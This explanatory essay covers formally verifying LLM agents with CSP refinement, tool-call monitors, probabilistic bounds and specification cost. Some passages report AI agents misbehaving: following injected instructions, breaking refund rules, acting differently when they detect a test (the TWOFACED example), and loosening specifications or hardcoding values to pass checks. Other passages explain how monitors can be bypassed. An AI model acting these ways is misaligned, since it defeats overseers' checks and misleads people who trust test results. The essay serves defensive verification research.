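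ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built, is stricter than the formula because it intervenes when either an assumption or a guarantee is broken. It reports the two separately, which helps an operator find out what went wrong. It can withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption before the agent reads it, though it can't undo what the tool has already done. But it checks text against fixed patterns, which can't cover every way an attacker might phrase an instruction.

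It is safer to drop the assumption and require the guarantee to hold whatever the tools return. Xiao and colleagues tried this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. Their contract blocks any call with side effects if the call's target, such as a recipient, first appeared in a tool result and isn't one that the task legitimately needs. It doesn't try to recognise attacks. Across 22 models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. On GPT-4o it fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%.

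A real deployment would probably do worse. Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real user wouldn't have. They also replayed recorded runs, so the figures don't show how an agent would react to a blocked call.

Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some made the agent give the attacker's answer in its reply, which a contract about tool calls doesn't cover. The other 18% used only legitimate values, so the attacker exploited a choice the contract had left open.

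*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) addresses the influence of the text itself. It presents a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that every program in it has a form of noninterference, which limits how data on one side of a security boundary can affect the other. The proof covers even agents that write and run their own code, and it doesn't depend on how the model reads a hostile page. However, the guarantee is termination-insensitive, meaning it ignores whether a program finishes, so hostile text might still make an agent hang.

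## Can a language model be shown to refine a specification?

AGENT, HASTY and the others are formulas of a line or two, so a checker can search their states. In a real payment system, a language model makes the choices. It writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

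`p(i) = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_V)`

Since e to any power is greater than zero, every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is never zero either. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that this holds for every string of tokens, including bizarre ones.

A tool call is also a string of tokens, so a model that has just received a request may call the payment tool without approval. This makes ⟨request, pay⟩ a trace of every model that samples from these probabilities, and the trace check rejects them all with the same counterexample it gave for HASTY. The failures check also rejects them, because a model can end its turn at any point without calling a tool. Neither check can distinguish a model that skips the approval in one run out of ten from one that skips it in one run out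 of a trillion.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives one output for each input. But someone would still have to examine every possible input, and many products use sampling instead. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) studied a small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps. The model scored 100% on its tests, but it also gave some probability to plans that broke the rules. These plans did not appear under greedy decoding, but sampling could produce them.

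An engineer can still prove something about the system around the model, or give up on proof and estimate how likely a violation is.

### Blocking forbidden events

The simplest approach is to run the specification itself as a monitor, in parallel with the model. If the two share all their events, each event needs both of them, so

`traces(MODEL ∥ SPEC) = traces(MODEL) ∩ traces(SPEC) ⊆ traces(SPEC)`

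This holds for any MODEL, even one whose traces include every possible sequence. The normal form of SPEC can serve as the monitor's program. The monitor stores the current node, allows an event if that node's row lists it, and blocks it otherwise.

The proof assumes nothing about the model, but it assumes that every payment passes through the monitor. Schneider (2000) warns in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the monitor's author has to find them all. For example, an agent with a web browser could bypass the monitor by paying through the bank's website. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot alter the monitor's memory.

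Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation. Such a monitor sees only one run, so it cannot enforce a rule about sets of runs, such as secrecy. It must also halt a run that is unacceptable so far, even if a later event would make it acceptable, because it cannot predict whether the program will reach that event. If a run breaks the rule, the monitor must reject it after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

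In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service, and the monitor then forbids the provider from doing anything except delivering it. But the provider can still stop and deliver nothing. The payment monitor has the same weakness. After an approval, it permits only *pay* and *failed*, so a model that produces neither breaks no rule the monitor can enforce.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property because a violation is evident at the 61st second, but a monitor cannot stop time. If the limit is 60 steps of the program instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the limit, although this does not help the person waiting.

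Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that a monitor that can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones can enforce more than a monitor that can only halt the program. It can enforce every safety property that the halting monitor can, as well as some liveness properties and some that are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, to enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, the monitor can hold back each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then release both.

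This trick doesn't work for a monitor that must allow or block each tool call immediately. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it must also leave compliant runs untouched. Nobody can take back the payment once it has gone out, and blocking it would disrupt runs in which the confirmation was about to follow. Delaying the payment would often fail too, because an agent usually waits for a tool's reply before it does anything else. The two would deadlock, with the agent waiting for the payment to go through and the monitor waiting for the confirmation.

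The monitor also has to detect violations. Ray contrasts a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, which needs only a counter, with a ban on emailing personal data to strangers. The ban needs a classifier to judge whether a text contains personal data, and the classifier will make mistakes. A stricter threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless emails, and no program that uses the same information can avoid this trade-off.

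### Monitors for tool calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a monitor that checks tool calls while the model is generating them. It records previous calls and their results. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C translates the rules into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether the record would still comply with them if the call were added. If not, the model has to generate something else. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can change a single argument in the middle of a call. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C resamples the whole call.

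Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a shop's customer service agent, had instructions to send refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but it tried to send one to a PayPal account when a customer insisted. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. Across the benchmark, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, as expected from a design that lets only compliant calls through. More surprisingly, the share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, perhaps because a rejected call often led the model to the step it had skipped. If the model produces no compliant call within the retry limit, Agent-C returns an error, which avoids breaking the rules but leaves the task undone.

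Some rules require an agent to act. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider a calendar agent that moves a meeting and tells a colleague the reason, a clinic appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. They analyze such hazards to derive four kinds of rules, covering sequences of tool calls that the agent must avoid, must perform, may perform freely, or may perform only after the user confirms. One rule requires the agent to email every attendee immediately after each calendar change. A monitor can block everything else until the agent sends the emails, but it can't make the agent send them. Doshi and colleagues have checked their design only as a small formal model and leave the program that would intercept real calls to future work.

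*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan) uses feedback to guide an agent's actions. A language model first translates the user's request into a logical goal and then into a plan, in which each step has a precondition and a result. A checker compares every proposed action with the plan. If the agent tries to transfer money before looking up the balance, the checker blocks the transfer and reports the missing step. If the agent declares the task finished too early, the checker makes it continue. The checker required a revision 292 times in 144 simulated tasks, and the agent found an acceptable action within three attempts in 198 of those cases.

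The guarantee ends after the third attempt, because the agent may then take its last proposed action unless that action is to declare the task finished. The system's traces can therefore still include forbidden events, so RefineAct does not establish trace refinement. It did reduce the share of tasks with a safety failure from 77% to 39%. Some of that reduction may come from a difference in the agent's model, since Batole and colleagues name GPT-o1 in one place and GPT-4o-mini in others.

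The plan itself can also be wrong. In the running example, a user wants to send Alice $500 if the balance exceeds $1,000. The plan requires only that the agent know the balance before the transfer, so a transfer from an account holding $800 would satisfy the plan if the user confirmed it.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates monitors as the most practical available method but notes that their guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. A monitor that checks each event as it comes can still deadlock with the agent, as happened with HASTY. Ruling that out requires checking the whole system before it runs.

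### Replacing the model with an internal choice

A refinement checker can't search the states of a large language model, but it doesn't have to. Let A be the set of events the model can choose from, and define

`ANY = ⊓ a ∈ A . a → ANY`

ANY has the same form as DF, the specification for freedom from deadlock. A model that always picks some event from A refines ANY, whatever its reasons. By the law for combined systems,

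`C[ANY] ⊑ C[MODEL]`

where C[…] stands for the monitor, the tools and everything else around the model. So if C[ANY] meets the specification, the real system does too, and the proof remains valid when the operator replaces the model with a newer one. The software around the model has to make sure that the model always picks something, for instance by turning an empty or unreadable reply into the event *failed*. The method doesn't cover secrecy, because the model can base its choices on a secret.

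Martin (2024), in *Modelling a Guardrail for an AI Control System Using CSP*, applied this idea to an artificial pancreas, a device that injects insulin into people with diabetes. With the event names simplified, the AI in the model is

`AI = reading → ((inject → AI) ⊓ (skip → AI))`

The model represents the patient's blood sugar as a whole number from 0 to 9 that rises and falls with meals, exercise and insulin. A safety system monitors this number and permanently hands control to a simple fixed algorithm once it reaches 8. If blood sugar goes above 8, the model raises an alert and stops, so a check for deadlock also checks for dangerously high blood sugar.

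FDR found no deadlock. When Martin removed the safety system, FDR returned a counterexample in which the patient keeps eating and the AI keeps withholding insulin. The proof covers every choice the AI could make, but it rules out only the danger included in the model. Martin left out low blood sugar for simplicity, so an AI that injected insulin at every reading would pass the check, even though too much insulin can kill.

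### TraceFix

TraceFix, Xia and colleagues' system for checking coordination protocols, uses the same abstraction for teams of agents. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6) takes a description of a task and lists the agents, the locks on whatever they share, and the channels for their messages. It then writes a process for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that translates into TLA+. Wherever an agent makes a judgement, such as whether to approve a draft or send it back, the process contains an "either/or", which works like ⊓. The model checker TLC explores both branches in every possible order of events, even if a real model would nearly always take the same branch. If TLC finds a fault, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the protocol.

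Xia and colleagues tried this on 48 tasks, from dining philosophers to chip manufacturing. The first version of the protocol passed in 30, and the other 18 needed one to four repairs each. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks.

In a task where seven agents write a survey paper, one deadlock took 97 steps to reach. A data analyst served each researcher once and then finished. A reviewer sent one researcher's section back for revision, and the researcher asked the analyst for new figures. Because the analyst had already finished, the researcher kept waiting for the figures, the reviewer waited for the revised section, and the editor waited for the reviewer. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation. No task took more than a minute to check.

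Passing the check only shows that the protocol is sound. To find out whether it helps real agents, Xia and colleagues ran the tasks in four ways:

- In the monitored version, each agent had its verified process in its instructions, and a monitor rejected any use of a channel, lock or message type that the protocol didn't declare.
- In the prompt-only version, the agents had the same kind of instructions but no such monitor.
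- In the mediated version, a central program handled all locks and messages for the agents.
- In the chat-only version, the agents had a shared chat room and no protocol.

They used two models, three levels of deliberately injected faults and three repetitions, which makes 3,456 runs. These are the results for the stronger model, GPT-5-mini, with 432 runs in each row:

| Version | Deadlock or livelock | Tool calls that hit a resource conflict | Runs that met every goal | Average share of goals met |
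|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 8.8% | 3.2% | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| Prompt-only | 21.1% | 7.3% | 69.7% | 86.2% |
| Mediated | 4.5% | 1.9% | 44.7% | 78.4% |
| Chat-only | 32.6% | 61.2% | 29.3% | 75.0% |

The mediated version got stuck least often, but fewer than half of its runs met every goal. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not adapt, whereas the monitored agents could improvise. With the weaker model, GPT-5-nano, average scores fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitored and mediated versions and by 30 to 36 for the other two.

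TLC had found every protocol free of deadlock, yet 8.8% of the monitored runs ended in deadlock or livelock. The monitor checks which operations an agent uses but not their order, so an agent can take two permitted locks in an order that its verified process never would. Such an agent doesn't refine its process, so the proof no longer applies to it. Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's position in its process, which would let the monitor check the order too. Livelock would remain possible because TraceFix doesn't check liveness.

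The reduction in deadlock and livelock from 31.1% to 14.1% comes from a separate experiment with 270 runs on 15 tasks. All runs used the monitor, and the only difference was whether the protocol had passed TLC's check. Average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The benefit was smaller on tasks where the check had run out of time, partly because some of those repairs simplified the protocol.

One of the faulty protocols required a developer agent to hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and another agent to hold the build server while waiting for the repository. TLC proved that this protocol can deadlock, but it never deadlocked in nine runs with real models.

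### Probability in CSP

Nine runs without a deadlock are still evidence of a kind, and one can ask how much. That requires a definition of what it means to meet a specification most of the time. Morgan, McIver and colleagues (1996), in *Refinement-oriented probability for CSP*, added a third kind of choice to CSP, in which a coin decides:

`FLIP = (heads → STOP) ₀.₅⊕ (tails → STOP)`

In ordinary CSP, a process meets its specification if it would pass every conceivable test. In the probabilistic version, it meets the specification with probability at least p if we expect it to pass at least p × T out of T tests.

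For a process that runs forever, this probability is often zero. Morgan and colleagues give the example of a system that must never fail more than k times in a row. Suppose that k is 2 and each attempt fails independently with probability 1%. The chance that three given consecutive attempts all fail is one in a million, but an endless run has infinitely many chances for this to happen, so it is certain to happen eventually. The same is true for any k and any failure rate above zero.

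Morgan and colleagues therefore give the specification a lifetime of n events, after which it diverges. Since a diverging specification permits anything, the system only has to satisfy the original specification for the first n events. The system in the example has about a 0.1% probability of breaking the rule within its first 1,000 attempts.

Applied to payments, an agent that skips the approval with probability q on each request obeys SPEC for n requests with probability

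`(1 − q)ⁿ`

If q is one in a million, the agent has a 99.9% chance of committing no violations over 1,000 requests, but only a 37% chance over a million requests. Whether q is acceptable depends on how many payments the agent will make.

An overall failure rate doesn't show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated on certain requests. Morgan and colleagues compare two ways to print scratch cards. The printer can place prizes at random under the windows of every card, or can print some cards with a prize under every window and others with none. A customer who scratches one window per card can't tell the difference. Similarly, an agent that fails 1% of its tests may have a 1% chance of failing on any request, or it may always fail on one kind of request that makes up 1% of the tests. In the second case, an attacker who finds that kind of request will succeed every time.

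### Calculating and sampling

For a short output, a program can calculate the probability of a violation directly from the model. Both Spieker and colleagues and *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treat text generation as a Markov chain, a graph in which each arrow carries a probability and the arrows out of each state add up to 1. A probabilistic model checker can then decide statements such as

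`P ≤ 0.001 [ F unapproved_payment ]`

which means that the model eventually makes an unapproved payment with a probability of at most 0.1%. Spieker and colleagues check this kind of statement for many inputs and report the share of inputs for which it holds.

The graph grows quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, so a program can explore only the most likely ones, but this can still give a reliable bound on the probability of harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines harm so that a harmful output stays harmful however it continues, which makes harmlessness a safety property and lets the search stop on a branch as soon as it turns harmful. Suppose the explored branches have a total probability of 95%, and harmful ones make up 0.1 percentage points of it. The unexplored 5% could all be harmless or all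 harmful, so the true probability of harm lies between 0.1% and 5.1%.

An agent that makes dozens of tool calls writes far too much text for this, which leaves sampling. Suppose that a tester runs the agent n times and sees no violation. If the true rate were q, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any q that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting it equal to 5% gives

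`(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n`

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 clean runs, and for one in a million, about three million. RefineAct took 54 seconds per task, so three million sequential runs would take about five years. Running them in parallel would take less time but would not lower the cost. For very small samples, the tester has to solve the equation exactly. The nine runs of the faulty TraceFix protocol, for example, rule out only deadlock rates above 28%.

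The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the agent will receive in use. Three million runs of the same ten requests wouldn't be such a sample. A random sample also wouldn't represent an attacker, who can try many requests and repeat whichever one works.

### When tests and deployment differ

Testers who have a formal specification can derive their tests from it. This is called conformance testing, and its best-known theory is the work of Jan Tretmans, who also helped develop the relation for inputs and outputs described in the previous section. After every trace s of the specification, the implementation may produce only outputs that the specification allows there, and silence counts as an output:

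`out(IMPL after s) ⊆ out(SPEC after s)`

To test a payment agent, a program plays the user and the approver. The program sends a request, waits for *ask*, replies with *deny* and expects *stopped*. HASTY fails because it pays where SPEC allows only *ask*. DEAF fails if it ignores the denial and falls silent, because SPEC doesn't allow silence there. SHIRKER passes, as it does in the refinement check. If an agent makes random choices, the tester has to repeat each test many times and hope that every choice occurs.

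The theory assumes that the real system behaves like some fixed process, which the tester can't see but can probe. Conclusions about deployment follow from the tests only if the same process operates in both. This is usually a reasonable assumption for ordinary software, but it failed for the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them.

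A language model receives much more information about its situation than a car engine does. Invented company names, round amounts or an empty mailbox can all indicate a test, and they are part of the text from which the model computes its next token. Such a model might behave like this:

`TWOFACED = (sandbox → AGENT) □ (live → HASTY)`

Here *sandbox* stands for any sign of a test, and *live* for its absence. Every test begins with *sandbox*, so three million tests would find no violation. The conclusion that the violation rate is below one in a million would be correct for sandboxes, but in use TWOFACED skips the approval every time. A model can behave this way without intending to deceive anyone if its training rewarded caution in settings that resembled tests.

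A tester can make the difference harder to spot by copying real requests into the tests, but can't be sure of removing every clue. A monitor avoids this problem because it also runs in deployment, where it blocks HASTY's payment just as it would in a test. It can also log every event it blocks, so the operator learns how often the model attempts a violation under real conditions, though the log includes only the kinds of violation the monitor can recognise.

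## What does it cost to write the specification?

Proofs, monitors and conformance tests all need a specification. Its writer has to choose the alphabet, write down the permitted behaviour, check that the text matches what people meant, and keep it current as the system changes. Published figures rarely separate the effort each of these tasks takes, and the largest figures mostly measure the effort spent on the proof.

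### What seL4 cost

The microkernel seL4 comes with unusually detailed accounts. The team that first verified it estimated in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years, which Murray and colleagues later put at 25. The 2009 estimate breaks down like this:

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification (4,900 lines) | 4 person-months |
| Prototype, including design and documentation | 2 person-years |
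| Kernel in C (8,700 lines) | 2 person-months |
| General tools and libraries for proofs | 9 person-years |
| Proof about seL4 itself | 11 person-years |

Writing the first version of the specification took four person-months, about 3% of the effort that went into the seL4 proof itself. The first stage of the proof then led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in a more detailed one. Roughly half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. Some of the effort counted as proof work therefore went into finding out what the specification should be. Murray and colleagues later spent 23 person-months removing the specification's visible open choices, almost six times the effort of writing the first version.

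The effort needed to update the proof after a change depended on how much of the proof the change affected. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to design and build and less than a person-week to verify. Another change touched less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used in many parts of the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

Many companies avoid most of this by skipping the proof. They write a specification in TLA+, let a model checker search a small instance of it, and then program the real system by hand. Amazon's engineers reported in 2015 that colleagues had learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results within two to three weeks. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, MongoDB and Datadog among the users, but points out that no tool checks whether the code still matches the specification. Programmers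 can therefore change the code without revising the specification, and its guarantees may no longer apply to the code.

### Cheaper proofs

AI has greatly reduced the largest item in the seL4 table. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library. The whole seL4 proof had 200,000 lines, though machine-written proofs may be longer than necessary.

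Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains why proofs suit language models so well. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a small, trustworthy program, the proof checker, rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. A program can also check whether the formulas in a specification are well formed, but not whether they match what their author meant.

Anthropic's project largely avoided this problem because its specification was almost free. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what the proofs cover. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds random input to a library in the hope of crashing it. For 239 such entry points, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. In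 CSP one could write this as

`NOCRASH = input → exit → SKIP`

The same one-line specification covers all 123 libraries. Nobody had to work out what each library was for, and the programmers who wrote the fuzz tests had already chosen where the input goes in. But because the specification doesn't describe what a library should do, a library that turned every photo upside down would pass.

Agents have general-purpose specifications too. DF, the specification for freedom from deadlock, applies to any system once someone supplies the alphabet. But HASTY satisfies DF even though it makes payments without approval. The rule that payments need approval has to come from someone who knows how the company handles its money.

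Once somebody has supplied a specification and a property to prove about it, checking whether the property holds now costs little. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), models must either prove a statement about a real-world TLA+ specification or refute it with a counterexample. GPT-6.1 Sol settled 44.3% of the targets within three attempts, at a computing cost of about $11 per settled target. Strelbytska and colleagues translated TLA+ specifications into Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Their agents then found proofs for 492 of 500 properties at about $2 each, far less than the cost of a person-year of work. The success rate is inflated, because they had picked the 500 from properties that their agents had already proved in another translation.

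### Specifications from prose

Language models can also draft the formulas. *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes models in CSP#, a dialect of CSP with program variables. One language model turns an English description into a plan that lists the variables, the actions and the conditions under which each action is possible. Another turns the plan into CSP#. A model checker then tests the result against the user's requirements, and a language model repairs it using any counterexamples, for up to five rounds.

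Zuo and colleagues tried this on 40 systems, most of them from the model checker's own library and six from a CSP textbook. Before any repair, 75% of the models met all their requirements, and after five rounds of repair all of them did. When language models wrote CSP# directly, without the plan or the repairs, between 37.5% and 52.5% of the resulting models met all their requirements. The median time per system was 4.34 minutes.

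One of the examples is a car that must never drive without somebody in it. The first version of the model fails because the owner can start the engine and get out, and the car then drives off. The repair adds a condition that the car can start driving only with the owner inside. This is the right fix if nobody has built the car yet. If the car already exists, the repair changes only the model, and the real car can still drive off empty.

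In Zuo and colleagues' work, users express what they want by describing each property in words and saying whether it should hold. The 40 systems have 133 such requirements, or a little over three each on average. A success rate of 100% means that the checker's verdict matched the user's expectation on all of them, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that no requirement covers.

In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further and have a language model write the requirements as well. Their system, VeriSpecGen, handles programs that take an input and return an output. It splits the description into small requirements and generates tests for each, including some the specification should accept and some it should reject. A task such as "find the most frequent element in a list" becomes three requirements: the list isn't empty,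 no other element occurs more often, and a certain rule breaks ties. In the example, the first draft of the specification accepts 2 as an answer for [1, 2], which the rule for ties forbids. Each test is linked to a requirement, so the system can use a failed test to find the clause that needs repair and leave the others alone.

With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen wrote 86.6% of the specifications in a benchmark correctly, compared with 59.0% when the same model wrote them in a single attempt. When the model judged and revised its own work without tests, it got 72.2% right. This kind of self-review slightly lowered the score of a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, from 29.3% to 27.0%.

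Specifications of systems that keep interacting are harder. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *TLA+-Bench*, gave models a description of a system and asked for a TLA+ specification. They counted the result as correct if the model checker could run it with the settings of an existing specification and found no violation of the properties named there. These are the results of the three strongest models on 100 specifications, with one attempt each:

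| Model | Correct | Valid TLA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 89% |

Most of the correct specifications were basic ones. Together, the three models got 25% of the basic specifications right and 2% of the rest. All three models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. Still, without feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 got 59.0% on VeriSpecGen's benchmark and 16% on TLA+-Bench. The lower score is more relevant to a payment agent, which has more in common with the systems in TLA+-Bench than with a function that searches a list.

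The most common failure concerned the TLA+ equivalent of the alphabet. In 64% of the failures, the specification was well formed but used names that didn't match the reference settings. When Bisharat and colleagues told the models which names to use, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 16% to 26%. A specification with its own names may be perfectly good, but using it in a monitor requires matching those names to the software's. If the specification uses *pay* and the software's tool is called `create_transfer`, somebody has to know that these are the same event, and whether `schedule_transfer` is too. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on 205 specifications and found that models specialised in programming consistently did worse than general ones, because they carried over patterns from ordinary programming languages.

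A model can also write the specification from the code, so nobody has to describe the system in English. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests this on real systems, starting with a spinlock, a simple mechanism that makes a program wait its turn. Bisharat and colleagues report that models handle its small examples but struggle with large ones. Such a specification helps with analysing a design, but it is of little use as a rule for the code it came from, because code refines any accurate description of itself. If the code makes payments without approval, an accurate specification permits them.

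### Specifications that check nothing

A specification written with little effort can pass its check because the check tests nothing of substance. Formal methods researchers call this vacuity. Bisharat and colleagues examined the 30 specifications from the three models that had passed, and found that 18 had passed this way. Nine described a system that never left its initial state. The other nine had been checked only for the types of their variables, for instance that a balance is a number, which holds for almost anything the system does. Excluding these 18 lowers the three models' success rate from 10% to 4%.

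Both faults have counterparts in the payment example. A system that never leaves its initial state corresponds to STOP, which passes every trace check. Checking only types is like using a specification that permits the eight payment events in any order, and HASTY would satisfy that specification.

People also write empty specifications. Of the 403 specifications with runnable settings that Bisharat and colleagues collected from public sources, 112 had no property to check, so a successful run shows only that the specification runs. Strelbytska and colleagues processed 16,459 specification-property pairs. Their AI translator judged 2,851 of the properties unprovable, and another 1,235 were trivial or vacuous. Some of the unprovable properties are false, but in the researchers' experience, more of them depend on an assumption missing from the specification, such as a limit that its author put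 only in the model checker's settings. These counts are rough because a language model made the judgements and may have introduced some of the faults in translation.

An author can test a specification with agents that ought to fail it. Checking HASTY and DEAF against SPEC in the failures model produces two counterexamples, as expected. Checking SHIRKER, the agent that reports a failure after every approval, produces none, so SPEC permits something nobody wanted. The check is quick, but it reveals this gap only if someone has thought of an agent like SHIRKER.

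### Repairs that weaken the specification

When a check fails, one can repair the system or the specification, and the checker is satisfied either way. Take LAX, the agent that treats its first approval as permission for good. The honest repair makes it ask every time. Adding a branch to the specification is quicker:

`WEAK = request → ((ask → …) ⊓ (pay → done → WEAK))`

The dots stand for the rest of SPEC, returning to WEAK at the end. LAX and HASTY both refine WEAK in all three models.

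AI agents make repairs of this sort when a passing check is their goal. *Specula* (2026) describes a system in which agents write TLA+ models of existing code. To test a model, the system records runs of the code and checks that the model can reproduce them. When a recorded run didn't fit, the agents tended to loosen the conditions on actions, add extra transitions, or simply write the recorded values into the model. Human experts had not repaired models this way, so earlier users of the method had less need to guard against it. The test itself invites the trick, because it requires only

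`recorded runs ⊆ traces(MODEL)`

and a model that permits everything passes. *Specula* therefore also checks in the other direction, for illegal actions that the model allows.

The harm done by loosening a model depends on whether the model represents the implementation or the specification. Extra behaviours in a model of the implementation can only cause false alarms, because a specification that permits all of the model's behaviours also permits the real ones. If the model is used as the specification, the implementation is allowed to do anything the loosening added.

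TraceFix, which writes and repairs coordination protocols for teams of agents, shows drift in the opposite direction. On some of the hardest tasks, the model checker ran out of time, and the repairs shrank the protocol by removing branches and retries. Xia and colleagues call the result semantic drift. The proof is valid for the smaller protocol but no longer covers some of the behaviour the task required. In the payment example, deleting *failed* would shrink SPEC, but the agent could then no longer report a broken payment service.

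Both kinds of drift are easier to prevent when the agent that has to pass the check can't edit the specification. Strelbytska and colleagues run the agent that writes proofs, an AI reviewer, and the program that accepts finished work under three separate user accounts. The program rejects any proof that alters the specification or contains a line such as `assume(false)`, which would make any statement provable. The agent can report that a property is false, but the reviewer has to retrace the counterexample. In one run the reviewer rejected such a report, and the agent went on to prove the property. This arrangement protects a specification only after somebody has approved it.

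### Did checking the meaning become cheaper?

The effort of writing down the permitted behaviour has fallen more than that of the other three tasks. A draft that used to require weeks of training in a formal language now takes minutes, although drafts for interacting systems are often wrong. Keeping a specification current has become somewhat easier because AI can redo the proofs after a change, but somebody still has to notice that the change matters. For example, any model of the old MCP protocol needs a new alphabet after the revision of July 2026. There is hardly any evidence that choosing the alphabet in the first place has become easier.

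Checking the meaning has become somewhat cheaper. Zuo and colleagues asked 20 people with a background in computer science, most of whom had never used CSP#, to model four systems. Half used PAT-Agent and the others could use anything else, including language models:

| | With PAT-Agent | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 12.9 minutes | 17.1 minutes |
| Properties stated correctly | 99.6% | 75.0% |
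| Reference properties with the right verdict | 96.9% | 66.3% |

Accuracy improved greatly, and participants saved a modest amount of time. However, they had all received clear descriptions of the systems and their requirements, so the experiment measured how well people can translate a known requirement into a formula. Such a tool gives less help to an author who is still working out the requirement.

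Automatic tests of a specification's meaning need a source of correct answers. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the expected outputs came from a program that a language model had written from the same description. If the description is ambiguous, the program and the specification may both reflect the same wrong reading, and then every test passes. This is a real danger because copies of one model often fail on the same tasks, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found. A person who knows what the description was supposed to mean could catch the error, but only by reading the tests or the formula.

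Checking an English description against a specification is slow, and it turns up differences. To validate their benchmark, Bisharat and colleagues had six people with TLA+ experience compare 400 descriptions with the specifications they described, with two readers per description. Of the descriptions used in the benchmark, the readers judged 83% fully faithful, 14% partly faithful and 3% unfaithful. GPT-5 had written these descriptions from the finished specifications. Turning a rough idea into a formula is presumably harder.

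The seL4 team found many of the faults in their specification while writing the proof, because they had to think about every line. If an AI system writes the proof and reports only that it succeeded, nobody has read the specification that closely. Failed proof attempts and suspiciously short proofs are therefore worth a person's attention.

### Rules in plain English

AI companies mostly describe the behaviour they want in prose. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a public document that explains how the company's models should act and weigh conflicting instructions. Prose can cover subjects such as tact or medical advice, for which nobody knows how to choose an alphabet. Anyone can read it and object to it, and a company can change a rule by editing a sentence.

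A rule in ordinary language takes less work to write than a formal specification, partly because it leaves questions undecided. For example, LAX complies with a literal reading of "the agent must obtain approval before it pays", because it obtains approval once and makes all its payments afterwards. Someone can write that rule without deciding which event may follow a second *request*, but SPEC's author had to decide and chose *ask*, so SPEC rejects LAX.

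This differs from an open choice in CSP. With P ⊓ Q, everybody knows that both alternatives are permitted. An ambiguous sentence has several readings, each permitting a different set of behaviours, and nobody knows which set counts. A cautious builder could try to satisfy all of them:

`behaviours(AGENT) ⊆ R₁ ∩ R₂`

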